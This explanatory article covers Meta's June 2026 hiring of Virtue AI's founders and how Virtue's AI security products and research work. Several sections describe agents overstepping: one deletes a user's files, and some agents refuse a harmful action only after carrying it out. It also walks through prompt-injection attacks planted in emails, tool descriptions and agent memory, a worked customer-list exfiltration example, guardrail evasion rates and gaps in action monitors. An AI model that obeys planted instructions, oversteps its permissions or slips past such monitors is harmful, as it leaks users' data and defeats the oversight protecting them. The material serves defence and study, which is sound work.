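# Meta's June 2026 hiring of the Virtue AI team into Meta Superintelligence Labs

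## The hiring, the startup and the lab

In June 2026 Meta hired three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a San Francisco startup that sells software for protecting AI systems against attack and misuse. Axios reported the hiring on 25 June in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. The three founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, were all university researchers. They were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds Meta's AI models and products. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of employees it had hired from the startup.

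The June story was based on an internal Meta post that Axios had seen. The story quoted nobody from either company by name and did not say how many "other team members" were moving with the founders. Meta first confirmed the hiring on the record in October, when its spokesperson Andy Stone talked to Gold about the team's exit. It is still unclear how many people Meta hired.

### Virtue AI

Virtue AI was about two years old at the time. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that co-led the startup's funding, lists its founding year as 2024 on the portfolio page *Virtue AI*.

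Virtue AI's four founders were Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo, according to the company's press release announcing its funding and *Why We Invested in Virtue AI*, a post by the other lead investor, Walden Catalyst. Guestrin is a Stanford computer scientist who directs the university's AI laboratory. He is best known for his part in XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning library, and has served as Virtue's chief scientist, according to The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford’s most influential AI figures of 2025*. Axios reported that Meta hired three of the founders and did not name Guestrin among them.

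Virtue AI's $30 million in funding became public on 15 April 2025. The company raised it across a seed round and a Series A, usually a young company's first two rounds from professional investors, and did not say how much came from each. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst Ventures led the funding. The other backers included Prosperity7, Factory, Osage University Partners and three individuals: Lip-Bu Tan, Amarjit Gill and Chris Ré. Tan was also Walden Catalyst's founding managing partner and had just become chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, according to SecurityWeek's *Virtue AI Attracts $30M Investment to Address Critical AI Deployment Risks*.

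The dates of the two rounds are less certain than the total. A 2026 company notice, *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*, refers to a "2024 Series A", while Lightspeed lists its stake as a seed investment made in 2025. The Series A may have closed some months before the company announced it, but then Lightspeed's seed investment would have come after the Series A, and seed rounds normally come first. April 2025, the date of the announcement, is the safest to use.

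At that point the startup had 20 people, and Li told Axios she planned to reach about 50 by the end of the year. Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025) listed customers in finance, healthcare and IT, along with "several frontier labs", meaning developers of the most capable AI models. Two customers, Uber and Glean, let the company use their names. Uber worked with Virtue on content filters for its generative AI applications. Glean makes AI software for workplaces, and its praise should count for slightly less because Lightspeed had also invested in Glean.

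Gold later reported that Virtue had worked with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. Meta had been a Virtue customer before it hired the team, according to *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), a long and admiring article that the Chinese technology site Leiphone published in July 2026.

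Leiphone also explained why these industries were buying. Banks, insurers and asset managers came first because they handle sensitive data under strict regulation, and for them deploying an AI system raises questions of audit and liability as well as engineering. Large technology companies and model developers worried instead that outsiders would manipulate or misuse their systems. In the year before the Meta hiring, demand also picked up among makers of office assistants, customer-service systems and coding tools. Many of their clients had wanted only help with emails and summaries, then found that an AI system connected to internal databases needed much closer control.

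### The three founders who moved

Bo Li, who was Virtue's chief executive, is an associate professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She works on trustworthy machine learning, which studies whether models hold up under attack, keep private data private and behave well on unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial examples and backdoors rank high among her research topics on the University of Illinois' *Bo Li* page. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that a model misreads it. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, usually during training, to make it misbehave when the trigger appears.

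Before the startup existed, Li worked with Song as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 and 2018, according to UChicago's *Bo Li*.

Song is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley who came to AI from computer security. Her research covers software, network and database security, applied cryptography, and the overlap between security and machine learning, according to *Dawn X. Song*, her profile from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which elected her in 2025. She has won a MacArthur Fellowship and co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence. At Virtue, she sat on the board, while Li and Koyejo had executive titles.

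Sanmi Koyejo, Virtue's chief responsible AI officer, is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford who specializes in measurement. In *Sanmi Koyejo*, he describes his Stanford group's work as building "measurement-theoretic foundations for trustworthy AI systems". In other words, the group studies whether a test of an AI system measures what people think it measures.

Koyejo's best-known paper, written with Rylan Schaeffer and Brando Miranda, challenged many researchers' belief that language models acquire some abilities suddenly once they grow past a certain size. It traced the apparent jumps to the choice of metric, as Stanford HAI reported. A score that gives credit only for a perfect answer can stay near zero and then jump, while a score that gives partial credit rises smoothly for the same models. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning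 conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Koyejo also worked on DecodingTrust, a method for testing OpenAI's GPT models for toxicity, privacy leaks, unfairness and fragility, which is close to what Virtue later sold.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

The division that hired them was a year old. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set it up in an overhaul at the end of June 2025, after Meta had fallen behind (Fortune, 30 June 2025). Meta had delayed its Llama 4 model at least twice, and the release in April 2025 drew little enthusiasm. That same month, Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta's AI research, announced that she would leave at the end of May (Fortune, 2025).

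Zuckerberg's answer was to put every AI team under one roof and to hire very aggressively. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, described the new structure from a memo that Zuckerberg had written to staff. MSL took in four groups:

- FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab
- the team that developed the Llama models
- the team behind the Meta AI assistant and related products
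- a new lab for the next generation of models

Alexandr Wang ran the whole organization as chief AI officer. Wang, then 28, had co-founded Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems, and had joined Meta as part of a deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, led alongside Wang and oversaw products and applied research. The memo listed another 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. Zuckerberg wanted new models that would reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

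Within four months, Meta reversed the expansion in part of the division. On 22 October 2025 it cut around 600 of MSL's several thousand jobs, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Cuts 600 AI Roles From Its Superintelligence Labs* (2025). Wang told employees by email. The cuts affected the research, product and infrastructure teams but not TBD Lab, a small new unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025). TBD Lab was probably the next-generation lab from Zuckerberg's memo, though the two accounts do not use the same name for it.

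Meta's stated reason for the layoffs was speed. An internal memo said that with smaller teams, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Semafor's *Meta to lay off 600 workers from its AI division* (2025) added that Zuckerberg worried about how little progress the spending had produced. The units that lost people included FAIR, where Koyejo would be going eight months later.

MSL kept recruiting. In March 2026 it hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people create their own AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a code editor. Wang, then still chief AI officer, announced the move to staff, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026). MSL hired the Virtue team three months later.

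### Safety, security, alignment and frontier risk

Four terms recur in accounts of the Virtue team's work, and people use them loosely. Gold, for instance, called the company an "AI safety startup" in one paragraph and an "AI security startup" two paragraphs later.

AI safety, the broadest of these terms, means preventing AI systems from causing harm, whatever its source. AI security is the part of that work that deals with attack, misuse and unauthorised action, so it usually involves an adversary. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Frontier risk is the risk that the most capable models will enable or cause very serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

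Security failures, alignment failures and frontier risks are all safety problems, and an AI assistant that reads and answers someone's email could present any of them. If a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant obeys, that is a security failure. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. If the owner asks for an empty inbox and the assistant deletes everything unread, that is an alignment failure, because the assistant pursued something other than what its owner meant. Frontier risk would come in if the model behind the assistant were skilled enough at hacking to help someone bring down a hospital's network.

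Virtue sold filters for ordinary bad output as well as defences against attackers. The founders' reasons for starting the company were similarly broad. In its 2025 article on the startup's funding, Axios wrote that they were prompted by "preventable security breaches", and gave the example of an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a discount for bereaved travellers that did not exist. The airline had to honour it. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so by the definitions above this was a safety failure rather than a security one.

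Leiphone reported that Li distinguishes alignment, which is about whether a system's goals, values and behaviour fit human intentions, from AI security, which is about whether the system can withstand attack, misuse and abnormal behaviour in real use. She thinks the two become hard to separate once agents are involved. This seems right, at least for the practical defences. If an agent is about to delete a company's database, a check on its permissions can stop the deletion whether an attacker planted the instruction or the agent misjudged its task. The check doesn't correct the misjudgement, though, so a company can buy a good deal of security and still have an alignment problem.

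### Timeline

- 2024: Li, Song, Guestrin and Koyejo found Virtue AI.
- 15 April 2025: Virtue AI announces $30 million in seed and Series A funding.
- 30 June 2025: News breaks of the overhaul that creates Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- 25 June 2026: Axios reports that MSL is hiring Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of the Virtue team.
- 2 October 2026: Semafor reports that Meta is letting the Virtue hires go.

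## What Virtue AI's technology did

Virtue AI sold software that attacks an AI system before launch to find out how it fails, and software that monitors the system once people are using it. According to Leiphone, customers first needed the test attacks, then live protection, and then extra controls for AI agents. Large companies also wanted records to show auditors.

Almost every public description of these products comes from Virtue, its business partners or trade sites repeating its announcements. The founders' research papers contain much more detail about methods and results. They are a good guide to how the products probably worked, though Virtue may never have used some of those methods in the software it sold.

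### Red teaming before launch

VirtueRed, the company's red-teaming product, automated the work of devising and trying ways to make an AI system misbehave, which specialists otherwise do by hand. Verdict's report on the company's funding said VirtueRed covered more than 320 categories of risk, including hallucination, privacy leaks, prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its own rules). After Virtue moved into agents, Techzine reported more than 1,000 categories and more than 100 attack algorithms.

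A test starts with a choice of risks, which depends on the business. In *Guarding the Age of Agents*, a talk on this research, Li said that the same behaviour can be severe in one field and fine in another. A broker might worry most about unauthorised trades, and a hospital about patient records. The software then generates test cases for each risk, runs them, checks whether each response broke a rule, and collects the failures in a report. Virtue presented the report as third-party evidence, but it had a financial interest in the results because it also sold the guardrails that a worried customer would buy next.

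The founders were building tests like this before the company existed. Koyejo and Li worked on DecodingTrust, the 2023 test of GPT models, and Li also worked on AIR-Bench, a 2024 test with prompts drawn from regulation. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper Li co-wrote, described DecodingTrust's prompts as mostly straightforward and openly unsafe, and so easy for a safety filter to spot. It also noted that AIR-Bench left out fields such as finance, law and social media.

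Agents need a different kind of test, because a tester has to see what they do as well as what they write. In May 2026, a month before the Meta hiring, Li, Song, Koyejo and others published a platform for this, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It has more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, where an agent can send money or delete files without hurting anyone. The project took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months.

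DTap uses one AI agent to attack another. The attacking agent gets a harmful goal and decides where to plant an instruction, for example in the user's request, a tool's description or an email. It can also use a "skill", a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. After each attempt, a program checks the simulated service for the result, such as whether the money left the account or the file reached the attacker. This is more reliable than asking a language model to judge the transcript. If the attempt failed, the attacker gets feedback on why and tries again, up to ten times.

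The agents nearly always refused when the researchers simply asked them to do the harmful task, but the prepared attacks succeeded much more often. The results from Chen and colleagues below separate indirect attacks, where an outsider plants an instruction while an innocent user is working, from direct attacks, where the user is the attacker. The "framework" is the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its actions.

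| Framework and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
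| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

These percentages are higher than the odds that a random malicious email would work, because the team first tuned the attacks until they succeeded against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and then replayed them on the others. But a determined attacker would tune the attack to the actual target, which the replays did not do. The table covers models from the first half of 2026 and earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

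The comparison between frameworks is more informative than the absolute numbers. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of indirect attacks from 46.7% to 35.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by two percentage points. So the software around a model matters a good deal for security. That finding is convenient for a company that sells such software, but the numbers support it.

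Virtue's advertised count of attack algorithms is much less meaningful. Li said in her talk that her group's red-teaming agent had about 15 algorithms and that adding more barely raised its success rate, because the new ones mostly overlapped with what the existing ones already covered. An agent with 100 algorithms may therefore not find many more weaknesses than one with 15.

### VirtueGuard

Nobody can test every situation in advance, so an AI system also needs protection while it runs. Virtue's product for this was VirtueGuard, a guardrail model that reads the system's inputs and outputs and flags anything that breaks a policy.

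Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025), a promotional post from a cloud company that offered the model to its customers, shows an example of the model's output. For a request to write a phishing email in a bank's name, the model returns a flag, two categories ("Non-Violent Crimes" and "Privacy"), a confidence score of 0.94 and a one-line explanation. The post says the model checks 12 categories of risk at once but lists only 11, ranging from violent crime and hate speech to jailbreaks.

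The post also gives performance figures:

- a response time of 8 milliseconds, against more than 400 for the big cloud providers
- an F1 score of 89%, against 76% for Amazon's Bedrock and 81% for Microsoft's Azure
- a false-positive rate of 5.8%, against 23.5% for Amazon

By 2026 Virtue was advertising average delays under 10 milliseconds and support for more than 100 languages, across text, images, audio, video and code, according to *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*. These are all claims by the company or its partner. The 2026 notice gives a single average for all types of content, though a video probably takes longer to check than a sentence.

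Speed matters more for agents than for chatbots. A person asking a chatbot one question won't notice a 400-millisecond delay. An agent that takes 50 steps, with a check at each, would lose 20 seconds if each check took 400 milliseconds, but less than half a second if each took 8.

The F1 score measures how well a guardrail avoids both missing unsafe content and flagging safe content. Recall is the share of unsafe items it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The guardrail's owner can usually trade one for the other by changing how confident the model must be before it raises a flag. Requiring less confidence catches more attacks but also annoys more innocent users with false flags.

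Together's post gives VirtueGuard an F1 of 89% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, but doesn't say what share of the test items were unsafe. If half were, a rough estimate is that VirtueGuard caught about 85% of the unsafe items and missed 15%. An F1 of 89% doesn't mean that it caught 89% of attacks, and the true figure could well be lower.

F1 also depends heavily on the test. Kang and colleagues ran 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples they built from over 150 real policies. Each unsafe example had a safe counterpart on the same topic, which made the test hard. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored below 21% in every field they tried, and 0% in finance. If that is the product Together compared with VirtueGuard, it scored 81% in that comparison. VirtueGuard was not among the 19, so the results don't show how far its own score would have fallen.

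The results make Virtue's claim that a small, fast guardrail isn't necessarily worse than a big one more believable. The 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 48.5%, compared with 42.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

At least one customer, the business software company ServiceNow, combined a small model with a large one to detect offensive content and prompt injection. Its *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* lists VirtueGuard-Text-Lite alongside gpt-oss-120b, a much more general reasoning model from OpenAI. ServiceNow didn't explain how the two divided the work, but a common arrangement is to have the small, fast model screen everything and send doubtful cases to the larger, slower one.

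### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an excellent guardrail produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real product.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are malicious. The guardrail catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 99 malicious actions and misses one, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. The company gets 10,098 alerts, of which only 99, about 1%, are real.

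If a person spent one minute on each alert, reviewing them all would take 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. If the guardrail instead blocked the actions automatically, it would interrupt legitimate work 9,999 times to stop 99 attacks. That is probably worthwhile for attacks that would empty a bank account, but probably not for ones that would produce a rude message.

VirtueGuard's advertised false-positive rate of 5.8% would be far worse here, producing about 58,000 false alarms, or nearly 600 for each real attack. The comparison is a bit unfair because Together's figure is for content rather than agent actions, and a customer could set a stricter threshold for alerts. But a rate that sounds low may still be unusable at scale. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

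If a second guardrail had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, running the 10,098 alerts through it would leave 98 real attacks and about 100 false alarms. About half the remaining alerts would be real, but the second guardrail would miss one more attack. In practice, two models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than this.

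Because of these trade-offs, a single score is a poor basis for buying a guardrail. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, worked with NVIDIA to compare guardrails on three public datasets. It reported the average F1 score along with the share of unsafe content caught, the share of safe content allowed through and the delay.

### Protecting agents

Virtue launched AgentSuite, its product for agents, in January 2026. Agents commonly reach outside applications through programs called MCP servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. Each server gives the agent a description of the tool and how to use it. The agent reads that description as text, so an attacker who can edit the description can plant instructions in it.

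Help Net Security's *Virtue AI AgentSuite enables enterprises to test and secure AI agents* lists the suite's main parts. A version of VirtueRed tests agents in more than 30 simulated environments. MCPGuard scans the code of MCP servers for known types of weakness and their tool descriptions for planted instructions. ActionGuard monitors the agent's sequence of actions as it works. The Unified Agent Gateway sits between the agents and all their tools, so the customer can apply the same rules to every tool call in one place.

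It isn't clear how often ActionGuard stopped anything by itself. The announcement promised to "prevent" insecure actions in real time, but the description of ActionGuard says that it alerts users to them. An alert that arrives after money has been lost can help an investigator but does little for the owner. Chen and colleagues found that agents' own defences have a timing problem too. Agents built on the OpenAI and Google frameworks often refused a harmful action only after carrying it out.

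Scanning MCP servers is worthwhile but catches only some flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of 24 known flaws, found 11 in servers, eight in the client software that connects to them and five in the kits developers use to build both. A scanner that looks only at servers would miss more than half of that small collection. The server flaws were mostly old-fashioned ones, such as passing a command to the operating system without checking it. The flaws elsewhere more often involved weak authentication or passwords left in the code.

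An agent's memory also needs monitoring, because an instruction planted there can take effect days later. According to Leiphone, Virtue's agent product checked memory along with tools, MCP, actions and network traffic. Song and Li had helped develop AgentPoison, an attack that plants misleading examples in an agent's memory or reference material.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) gives the best public account of how to check an agent's actions. In the system it describes, a language model reads policy documents and breaks them into rules simple enough to mark true or false. The system groups the rules by the action they govern, so an attempt to delete data brings up only the rules on deletion. For each rule, it collects evidence from what the agent has seen and done so far, then runs a formal check.

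Some rules matter more than others, and the language model may have extracted some of them badly. ShieldAgent therefore gives each rule a weight, learned from examples, and calculates how well the rules fit two possible worlds: one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. It allows the action if

P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user sets. A higher ε makes the system stricter.

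On recorded runs of web agents under attack, ShieldAgent judged 90.4% to 91.7% of cases correctly, depending on the type of attack. It wrongly flagged an average of 4.8% of safe runs. Each case took 31 to 34 seconds. A case is a whole series of actions, so this time is not directly comparable to VirtueGuard's 8 milliseconds for a piece of text. But the roughly four-thousandfold gap suggests that the sub-10-millisecond claim applies to quick content checks and not to careful reasoning about an agent's behavior.

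ActionGuard may well be derived from ShieldAgent. In her talk, Li demonstrated a prototype security agent based on the paper, attached to a stock-trading agent that a planted instruction had taken over. The prototype flagged the risky trade, named the policy it broke and suggested what to do next. If ActionGuard worked the same way, Virtue must have made it much faster or accepted the delay for important actions.

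Song worked on a simpler approach. *Progent* (2025) describes rules for which tools an agent may use and how. A rule might let the agent read only the 20 most recent emails, or send messages only to Alice. Anything that no rule allows is blocked. The check applies the rules mechanically, so clever wording in an email can't change the result. The hard part is writing the rules, which have to change as the task develops, and Progent gives much of that job to a language model.

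### Policies and audit logs

Most large companies already had written rules about AI, but little software could apply them. To address this, Virtue AI (2026) announced PolicyGuard on 28 April, two months before the Meta hiring. A customer could describe a rule in ordinary language or upload an existing PDF, and PolicyGuard would turn either into rules that the guardrail could enforce. The customer could also add any of more than 30 ready-made rule sets, based on laws and standards such as the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's privacy law) and the requirements of FINRA, which regulates American brokers.

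PolicyGuard applied the rules to text, tool calls and multi-step tasks. It gave a reason for every decision to allow or block something and recorded violations by user. AgentSuite also kept a central log of agents' conversations, actions and tool calls, and let customers limit each agent's access according to its role.

The hard part is turning a policy into a rule. "Do not share customer data outside the company" is fairly easy to check, but "Treat customers fairly" is not. ShieldAgent's method repeatedly asks a language model to make vague rules more concrete, and a human expert can then review the result. A company that uploads its handbook and skips that review is relying on the model's interpretation. A set of rules labeled "GDPR" can enforce only the parts of the law that can be observed in what an AI system reads, writes or does.

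A bank's compliance officer has to produce logs when a regulator asks what happened. Logs don't stop anything by themselves, but they help improve the rest of the system. When a guardrail blocks something by mistake, the customer can see from the recorded reason which rule to fix.

### One email, followed through

A single attack shows how the layers fit together. An employee asks an AI assistant to read the emails about tomorrow's meeting with a supplier and prepare some notes. One email comes from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction, designed to get the company's customer list out of the building. The assistant takes the instruction for part of the job. It then:

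1. opens the customer list in the sales database
2. copies some of the names into the meeting notes
3. shares the notes with the people on the email thread, one of whom is the attacker

Assistants routinely open databases, write notes and share them, so a filter that checked each of these steps separately would be unlikely to block any of them. Chen and colleagues included a similar case in their tests, in which a forged email thread makes it look as though the user has already approved sending out confidential data.

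Red teaming before launch could have prevented this. If a test had shown that the assistant follows instructions in emails, the company could have made it ask before sharing anything with outsiders. Chen and colleagues found that agents were especially vulnerable in email, messaging and calendar applications, so the company would have had good reason to run such a test.

Once the assistant is running, VirtueGuard has the first chance to catch a malicious instruction, when the email arrives. A blunt command to ignore previous orders and send the customer list is fairly easy to spot. It is harder to catch a polite note that the supplier "will need the usual customer details", because plenty of honest emails say the same thing, and flagging them all would soon give the security team more alerts than it could review.

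MCPGuard would not help in this case, because nothing is wrong with the email tool or the database tool. The malicious text is in the data that passes through them. If the attacker had tampered with the email tool's description instead, MCPGuard would be the layer most likely to detect it.

Access control could stop step 1. An assistant that prepares meeting notes may not need the sales database, and it can't leak a customer list it can't open. This is one of the best defences here, but it makes assistants less convenient, since people buy them largely for their access to everything.

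ActionGuard has its best chance of catching the attack at step 3, because it can check the whole sequence. The assistant has read an outside email, opened confidential data that nobody asked for, and is about to send some of that data to an address from the email. Together, these actions look suspicious. But ActionGuard has to run the check before the notes go out, and it has to connect the names in the notes to the database they came from.

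A simpler, fixed rule in the style of Progent would also work at step 3. If the assistant may share files only with colleagues, the attacker gets nothing, however persuasive the email was. PolicyGuard could use the company's handbook to produce a less strict rule that lets customer data leave the company only with a manager's approval.

If every layer fails, the log will at least record which email started the leak, what the assistant opened and who received the notes. It should also prompt a check of the assistant's memory, because a saved note that this "supplier" always gets the customer details would cause the same leak at the next meeting.

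### What guardrails still miss

Attackers can disguise unsafe requests to get past guardrails. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading guardrails had all caught, and added text designed to mislead the guardrails. The most robust of the five, WildGuard, let through 19.8% of the altered examples. The least robust, IBM's Granite Guardian, let through 92.8%, even though it was among the best performers on ordinary examples.

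Guardrails also miss a lot of unsafe content when nobody is trying to evade them. On social media content, the 19 guardrails had an average precision of 70.1% but an average recall of 47.9%, so on average they missed more than half of the unsafe material. Developers seem to have tuned them to avoid annoying people. Under Instagram's policies, the average F1 score was 71.5% for hate speech but 27.3% for people misrepresenting their identity. Most of the policies behind the test came from Western institutions and global platforms, so the test reveals little about harms particular to other places. Support for 100 languages doesn't show how well guardrails detect those harms either.

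Agents are worst at avoiding harm that is spread over several steps. In the DTap tests, they resisted requests for openly forbidden content fairly well but did much worse at preventing data leaks and misuse of privileges, where each step resembles normal work. Chen and colleagues concluded that written instructions to be careful are not enough and that agents need controls outside the model.

Such controls help, but agents still fail often. Chen and colleagues attached ShieldAgent to a working web agent and measured how often the agent obeyed every policy in its completed tasks. On GitLab, a site for managing code, the rate rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. On a maps site, where the agent did best, it rose from 67.9% to 80.5%. ShieldAgent beat every other guardrail in the comparison, but the agent still broke a policy in roughly a fifth to a half of its completed tasks, depending on the site.

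A guardrail can also act only on what passes through it. It can't stop employees from pasting company data into an AI tool that their employer doesn't know about, which is presumably why Virtue added a product called Shadow AI in 2026 to find such tools. And some attacks would look like legitimate work to any monitor. If the company in the email example really did send customer details to that supplier every month, and the attacker had broken into the supplier's real email account, the assistant would be sending the usual data to the usual address, and the company would probably find out only if someone phoned the supplier.

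## Why Meta wanted agent security in 2026

Meta's personal AI agent, which was about eleven weeks from launch when Axios reported the Virtue hiring, best explains why Meta wanted a team of AI security specialists. The new safety rules Meta published in April for its most capable models explain some of the hiring. On 12 June, a US government order also led a competitor, Anthropic, to switch off its two newest models, but that probably explains very little of Meta's decision.

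### The agent Meta was building

Meta employees had been using the company's agent, Muse, since early 2026, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha, a vice president at MSL, admitted that letting the agent run unattended with employees' inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned".

In August, Zuckerberg published an essay about an agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf", as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Meta launched Muse on 8 September.

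A user gives Muse a job by messaging it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can open a browser, fill in forms, send emails, book travel and negotiate a lower bill, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it remembers details that might be useful later, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. To do this, it needs access to the user's apps, which can include email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home devices. Meta modelled Muse on the open-source agent OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*.

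Meta also calls its models Muse. The agent launched on Muse Spark, a model family introduced in April, and probably used version 1.3, which Meta had released six days before the launch. Wang said at the time that the update would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). On 12 October Meta released a more capable series of models, which it promised in *Muse Wonder* (2026) would soon power the agent, starting with paying subscribers.

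At launch, Muse was available only in the United States to people aged 18 and over, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. It had a free tier, and heavier users could pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Despite the limited launch, Meta said it had built Muse to work for billions of people.

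Two accounts connect the agent to the hiring. In the memo that Axios saw, Meta justified the hiring by citing the "increasingly capable agents" it was building. Leiphone reported that Li and her colleagues seriously considered the move because of Meta's work on "personalized agents". Both accounts flatter the people involved, and Meta was unlikely to give an unflattering reason in a memo welcoming new staff. But Sheasha's dates support both accounts, since by June Meta's own staff had been trying out the agent for months and had seen it go wrong.

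### What a mistake can cost

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone has read it. In an embarrassing example for Meta, its employee Summer Yue had given an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. Her account of it on X went viral, Axios reported.

Email access is especially risky because banks, shops and social networks send password-reset links to users' inboxes. An attacker who got an agent to forward one of these messages might take over an account that the user had never connected to the agent. The inbox also holds private messages from other people, who never agreed to let an agent read them.

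Purchases put money at risk directly. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe, more than a million businesses accept Link, and for the others Link issues a virtual card that works only once, for the purchase the user approved. This keeps the real card number away from Muse and limits what a thief could spend. It helps less if the user approves the wrong purchase because Muse misinterpreted the request or was manipulated by an attacker. The user may still get the money back, since Link offers free returns on eligible purchases, but there is no similar remedy for an email that Muse has already sent.

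Muse would also have millions of users running much the same assistant, so an attacker who found wording that worked on one copy could send it to everyone. That makes it worth spending a lot of time looking for such wording. An attack on an assistant that a company built for itself may fail elsewhere, because each company has its own mixture of tools and settings.

Meta was also training its models to be more persistent. With Muse Wonder it advertised "Active Focus", which means the model tries other approaches when something blocks its way. This is useful when a website is down, but not when the user has deliberately withheld a permission, so the agent has to tell the difference. Meta said the model asks for clarification when needed and checks with the user before important actions.

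### The safeguards Meta built

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent might be under attack at any moment. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers, which keeps the agent separate from other users' agents. The agent works in an isolated part of that machine called the runtime cell. Sheasha explained that even full administrator rights inside the cell don't give control over the rest of the machine.

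The most important safeguard is a separate program called Sentinel, which must approve anything that leaves the machine. For example, when a user asks for a train ticket and Muse tries to buy one in its browser, Sentinel checks the request against what the user has already authorised. It then allows the purchase, blocks it or asks the user. Muse can't override the decision. It can use the user's passwords and payment details but can't see them.

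Another set of models, also outside the cell, checks the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and for requests that raise frontier risks. The user can see a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and can let it read email but not send it.

These safeguards leave some gaps. An attacker could plant an instruction that relies on a permission the user has already given, such as permission to email a colleague. Asking the user to approve every action would close this gap, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Meta's executives told Axios they were aware of this problem, and Muse asks only about more sensitive actions.

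Meta expected some attacks to succeed. On launch day, it opened its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to everyone. The top reward was $300,000, with up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affected a single user. Meta had rushed to fix a serious flaw in the virtual machine just before launch, according to Koebler's *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026). Later in September, it strengthened Muse's warnings to users after an outside researcher reported a security flaw, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

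Much of this resembles what Virtue sold. Sentinel does a similar job to Virtue's gateway and ActionGuard, and Meta's models for inspecting inputs and outputs do a similar job to VirtueGuard. Both companies also kept audit logs. Meta had been using Muse internally for months by June, so it had probably settled much of the design before the Virtue team arrived.

This makes it unlikely that Meta hired the team to get a missing product. That fits Leiphone's account of Meta as a hard customer to win over, which had its own model, product and security teams and came to value Virtue's people as well as its tools. People who had spent years attacking agents would still have helped Meta find the holes in its design.

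### Meta's rules for its most capable models

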